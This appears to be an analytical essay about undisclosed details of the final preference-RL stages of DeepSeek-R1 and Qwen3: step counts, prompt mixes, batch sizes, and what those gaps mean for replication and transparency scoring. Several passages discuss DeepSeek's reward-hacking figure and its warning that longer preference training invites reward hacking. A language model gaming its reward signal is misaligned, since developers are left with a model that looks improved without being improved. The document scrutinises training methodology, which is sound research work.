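The reports on R1 don't give the length of its first RL stage. The earlier estimate of 2,500 steps assumed that R1's steps took as long as R1-Zero's. With the same GPU time, the first stage would have had about 6,700 steps if each took half as long, but only about 1,100 if each took 50% longer. Readers therefore can't tell how much reasoning RL came before the preference rewards, a key detail of any recipe that puts preferences last. The length of this stage affected R1 only indirectly, because DeepSeek used the stage only to produce a model that wrote SFT data. A longer stage might have led that model to write better solutions or merely longer ones.

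The DeepSeek-R1 report doesn't give the share of general prompts in the last 400 steps. If the batch size carried over from the first stage, a 10% share would mean about 20,000 responses scored for helpfulness or safety, and a 90% share about 184,000. This wide range makes it hard to compare R1 with any other recipe. Knowing the share would also help explain failures. If a team repeats the stage and its model gets worse at programming, it may have used too few reasoning prompts, or its preference model may be easier to exploit than DeepSeek's. These problems need different remedies.

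The batch size is slightly uncertain. At 16 updates per round of generated responses, R1-Zero's 10,400 steps make exactly 650 rounds, but 1,300 steps would make 81.25 rounds and 1,700 would make 106.25. DeepSeek may have rounded the step counts, stopped partway through a round, or changed the size of the rounds for this stage. Any of these would be consistent with the statement that the stage kept "most of the parameters".

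**DeepSeek doesn't explain how it chose 400 steps.** It says that more steps may lead to reward hacking, but that isn't a reason to stop at 400 in particular. Quality could have peaked at step 300, or it could have kept improving until step 1,000. Someone with a different preference model can't adapt the number without knowing what DeepSeek monitored to choose it.

DeepSeek may have chosen 400 steps by looking at the Codeforces curve in its reward-hacking figure. If so, the final Codeforces score it reports for R1 may be too high, because choosing a stopping point by its effect on a benchmark tends to inflate the score on that benchmark, usually by a small amount. There is no evidence that DeepSeek did this, but it could have settled the question by stating how it chose the number.

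The reward-hacking figure extends to 700 steps, but R1 had only 400 steps with preference rewards, so at least part of the curve must come from a different or longer run than the one that produced the released model. DeepSeek tested its language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, so this run could also have used a smaller model.

Readers can't place R1 on the curve either. The figure shows the share of Codeforces problems solved in one attempt, while the results for each stage use a rating, and the two can't be converted without the problems behind the figure. The reward axis is also hard to interpret. If it shows raw scores from the helpfulness model, a one-point rise means a predicted chance of about 73% that the new response beats the old one. But the axis is labeled only "Reward Score", so it may instead show DeepSeek's total general reward, which includes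 a format term and would also rise if the model simply learned the format.

DeepSeek also reports no KL divergence for these steps. If it kept replacing the reference model every 400 steps, it did so at step 1,600, three quarters of the way through training with preference rewards. In that case, even a reported divergence at step 1,700 would have covered only the last 100 steps.

### Qwen3 has the opposite gap

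For reasoning RL, the Qwen3 Technical Report gives the number of problems, the number of steps and the AIME 2024 scores at the start and end, but not the batch size. For general RL, it lists the tasks, the kinds of reward and the scores immediately before and after the stage, but not the number of steps or prompts. The DeepSeek-R1 paper reports how long the preference reward was used but not what effect it had.

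Qwen3-32B lost 1.5 points on LiveCodeBench during general RL, but readers can't calculate the rate of loss without knowing how long the stage lasted. If it lasted 50 steps, the model lost an average of 3 points per 100 steps, and a longer stage could have lowered the score much further. If it lasted 500 steps, the average loss was 0.3 points per 100 steps, and a developer could extend the stage considerably with little concern. Even this average would be a crude guide, since losses needn't build up evenly.

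Qwen also gives the length of reasoning RL (170 steps) only for its 235-billion-parameter model and the stage-by-stage scores only for its 32-billion-parameter model. Readers therefore can't compare the length of reasoning RL with the later drops in score for either model.

Qwen's report also omits the number of human judgements used to train its preference model and the share of general RL prompts that model scored. If that share was only 5%, for example, the results are weak evidence about preference rewards, and most of the gains and losses probably came from rules, tools and reference answers.

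### What the gaps do to replication

Each missing number multiplies the combinations that someone repeating a recipe might have to try. For R1, they might try three lengths for the first RL stage, either two or three passes of SFT, three shares of general prompts and two batch sizes for the second RL stage, which makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations. DeepSeek puts the cost of R1's training at $82,000, assuming $2 per GPU-hour, so running every combination from start to finish would cost about $3 million. Sharing early stages between combinations would reduce the cost considerably, but few academic groups could afford even a quarter of the $3 million.

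The scores for Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 help a little. For example, a team could stop the first RL stage when its model reached Dev2's 74.0% on AIME 2024 and treat that as a match. This doesn't work for the last 400 steps because there is no score for step 1,300, where they begin.

A team that guessed every missing number correctly would still have to build its own reward models. DeepSeek has released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller distilled models, along with inference code and a sample of data. It doesn't list the two reward models, the preference pairs, the training code or any of the Dev checkpoints among the released material. A different preference model would have different weaknesses, so 400 steps might be too many or too few. In NVIDIA's tests, training against a 7B preference model tended to collapse, while training against a 72B one did not.

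Reviewers and critics have reached quite different conclusions about R1's openness, but they are mostly talking about different things. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the Nature paper, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* presents a published commentary that criticizes the same paper as opaque about its training data and hard to reproduce. The algorithm is public, and many groups have used it, but nobody outside the company can rerun the recipe on the original data.

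The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), shows the same split between training stages and data. CRFM gives a developer one point or none on each of a long list of indicators. DeepSeek got the points for disclosing its model's training stages and for describing what each was meant to do. It got only 5 points on the 20 data indicators, with none for describing the data well enough for others to replicate it or for giving an outside organization access.

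These scores would barely reflect the details missing about R1's final stage. The indicator for stages requires a clear and complete description of them, but DeepSeek earned the point without giving the length of the first RL stage. The indicator for development time explicitly doesn't require a breakdown by stage, so reporting 80 hours for all of R1's training was enough. A developer could get full marks on both without showing whether its preference stage was brief or long.

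### Why the information might be missing

Little documentation explains why developers leave these facts out. Stanford CRFM says it may give the point for data access to a developer that justifies keeping narrow parts of its data private, and it records no information from DeepSeek on the subject. The reports do contain some evidence against two of the obvious explanations.

DeepSeek supplied the step counts, temperature and data sizes eight months after the preprint, so it must have had them or been able to recover them. Missing records are therefore an unlikely explanation for why the preprint left them out.

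The other possible explanation, that the missing experiments cost too much, seems weak. R1-Zero took about 9.75 GPU-hours per step. At that rate, repeating R1's last 400 steps without the preference reward would have taken about 3,900 GPU-hours, or $7,800 at DeepSeek's assumed price. Testing the checkpoint at step 1,300 would have cost far less. DeepSeek also ran a test of about 5,000 steps on the distilled 7B model for a language reward that nobody considered especially risky.

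Privacy could explain some of the missing data. DeepSeek took prompts for its preference pairs from open datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data for improving the model. That agreement doesn't by itself permit publication, so DeepSeek may not have been free to release the users' prompts. But this is a guess, and it wouldn't explain a missing step count or mixing ratio, which contain no user data.

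Commercial secrecy is a more natural explanation for the ratios. Rivals can all download the same competition problems, but finding a good mixture of general tasks takes many failed runs. Some final stages may also have no simple description. Qwen says that its reasoning RL improved steadily in a single run without manual changes to the settings, but doesn't say this about its general RL. If a team restarts a stage several times, reweights the tasks and then picks the best checkpoint, there may be no single step count to report. MiniMax did change its task weights during M1's training.

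Developers may simply think readers don't care about the final stage. Reasoning RL was new in early 2025, and a preference stage at the end looked routine because companies had been running them for years. That would fit the R1 preprint, which gives the stage a single paragraph. It fits the V3.2 report less well, since by then DeepSeek had published its own evidence that the preference reward could do damage.

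### Who releases enough to fill the gaps

Ai2 comes closest to full disclosure. For both Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, it has released training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and final weights. This makes mistakes in the reports less serious. For instance, *Tülu 3* gives two values for the 70B model's KL coefficient, but a reader can look for the right one in the training code. Readers have no equivalent way to find out whether R1's general prompts numbered 66,000 or 78,000.

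Intermediate checkpoints are even more useful, because other people can use them to run the experiments that the developer skipped. Ai2 reports no run with DPO after reinforcement learning, but anyone with enough GPUs can take the public SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3, train it on the public problems with rule-checked rewards, and then apply DPO with the public preference pairs. Comparing the result with the released model would test the effect of order fairly directly at 8 billion parameters, though for a model that writes short solutions. OLMo 3 allows a similar test with long reasoning, but it would take much more compute.

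NVIDIA has released the post-training dataset for Llama-Nemotron and the code libraries it used. The HelpSteer2 prompts are also public, so most of what went into the 253B model's 30 preference steps is available. But a reader would still need the checkpoint from just before those steps to measure how they affected the released model's reasoning.

Qwen and DeepSeek release weights but not the data or code for their final stages, and Moonshot hasn't released k1.5's weights. A researcher could use R1's final weights to continue training it against an open preference model and have people rate its responses every 50 steps. This would show whether further preference training harms R1, but not whether the original 400 steps had already harmed it.

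DeepSeek's distilled models are a better starting point for an experiment. DeepSeek fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples that it used for Dev3, and gave them no reinforcement learning afterwards. This makes them rough stand-ins for Dev3, though they have different base models and between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. A group could train the 7B version for 1,300 steps with rule-checked rewards, then split the run into two branches for the last 400 steps, adding a preference reward in one and using rules alone in the other. The difference between the branches would be the first direct estimate of what R1's last 400 steps did, though a 671-billion-parameter model might have reacted differently.
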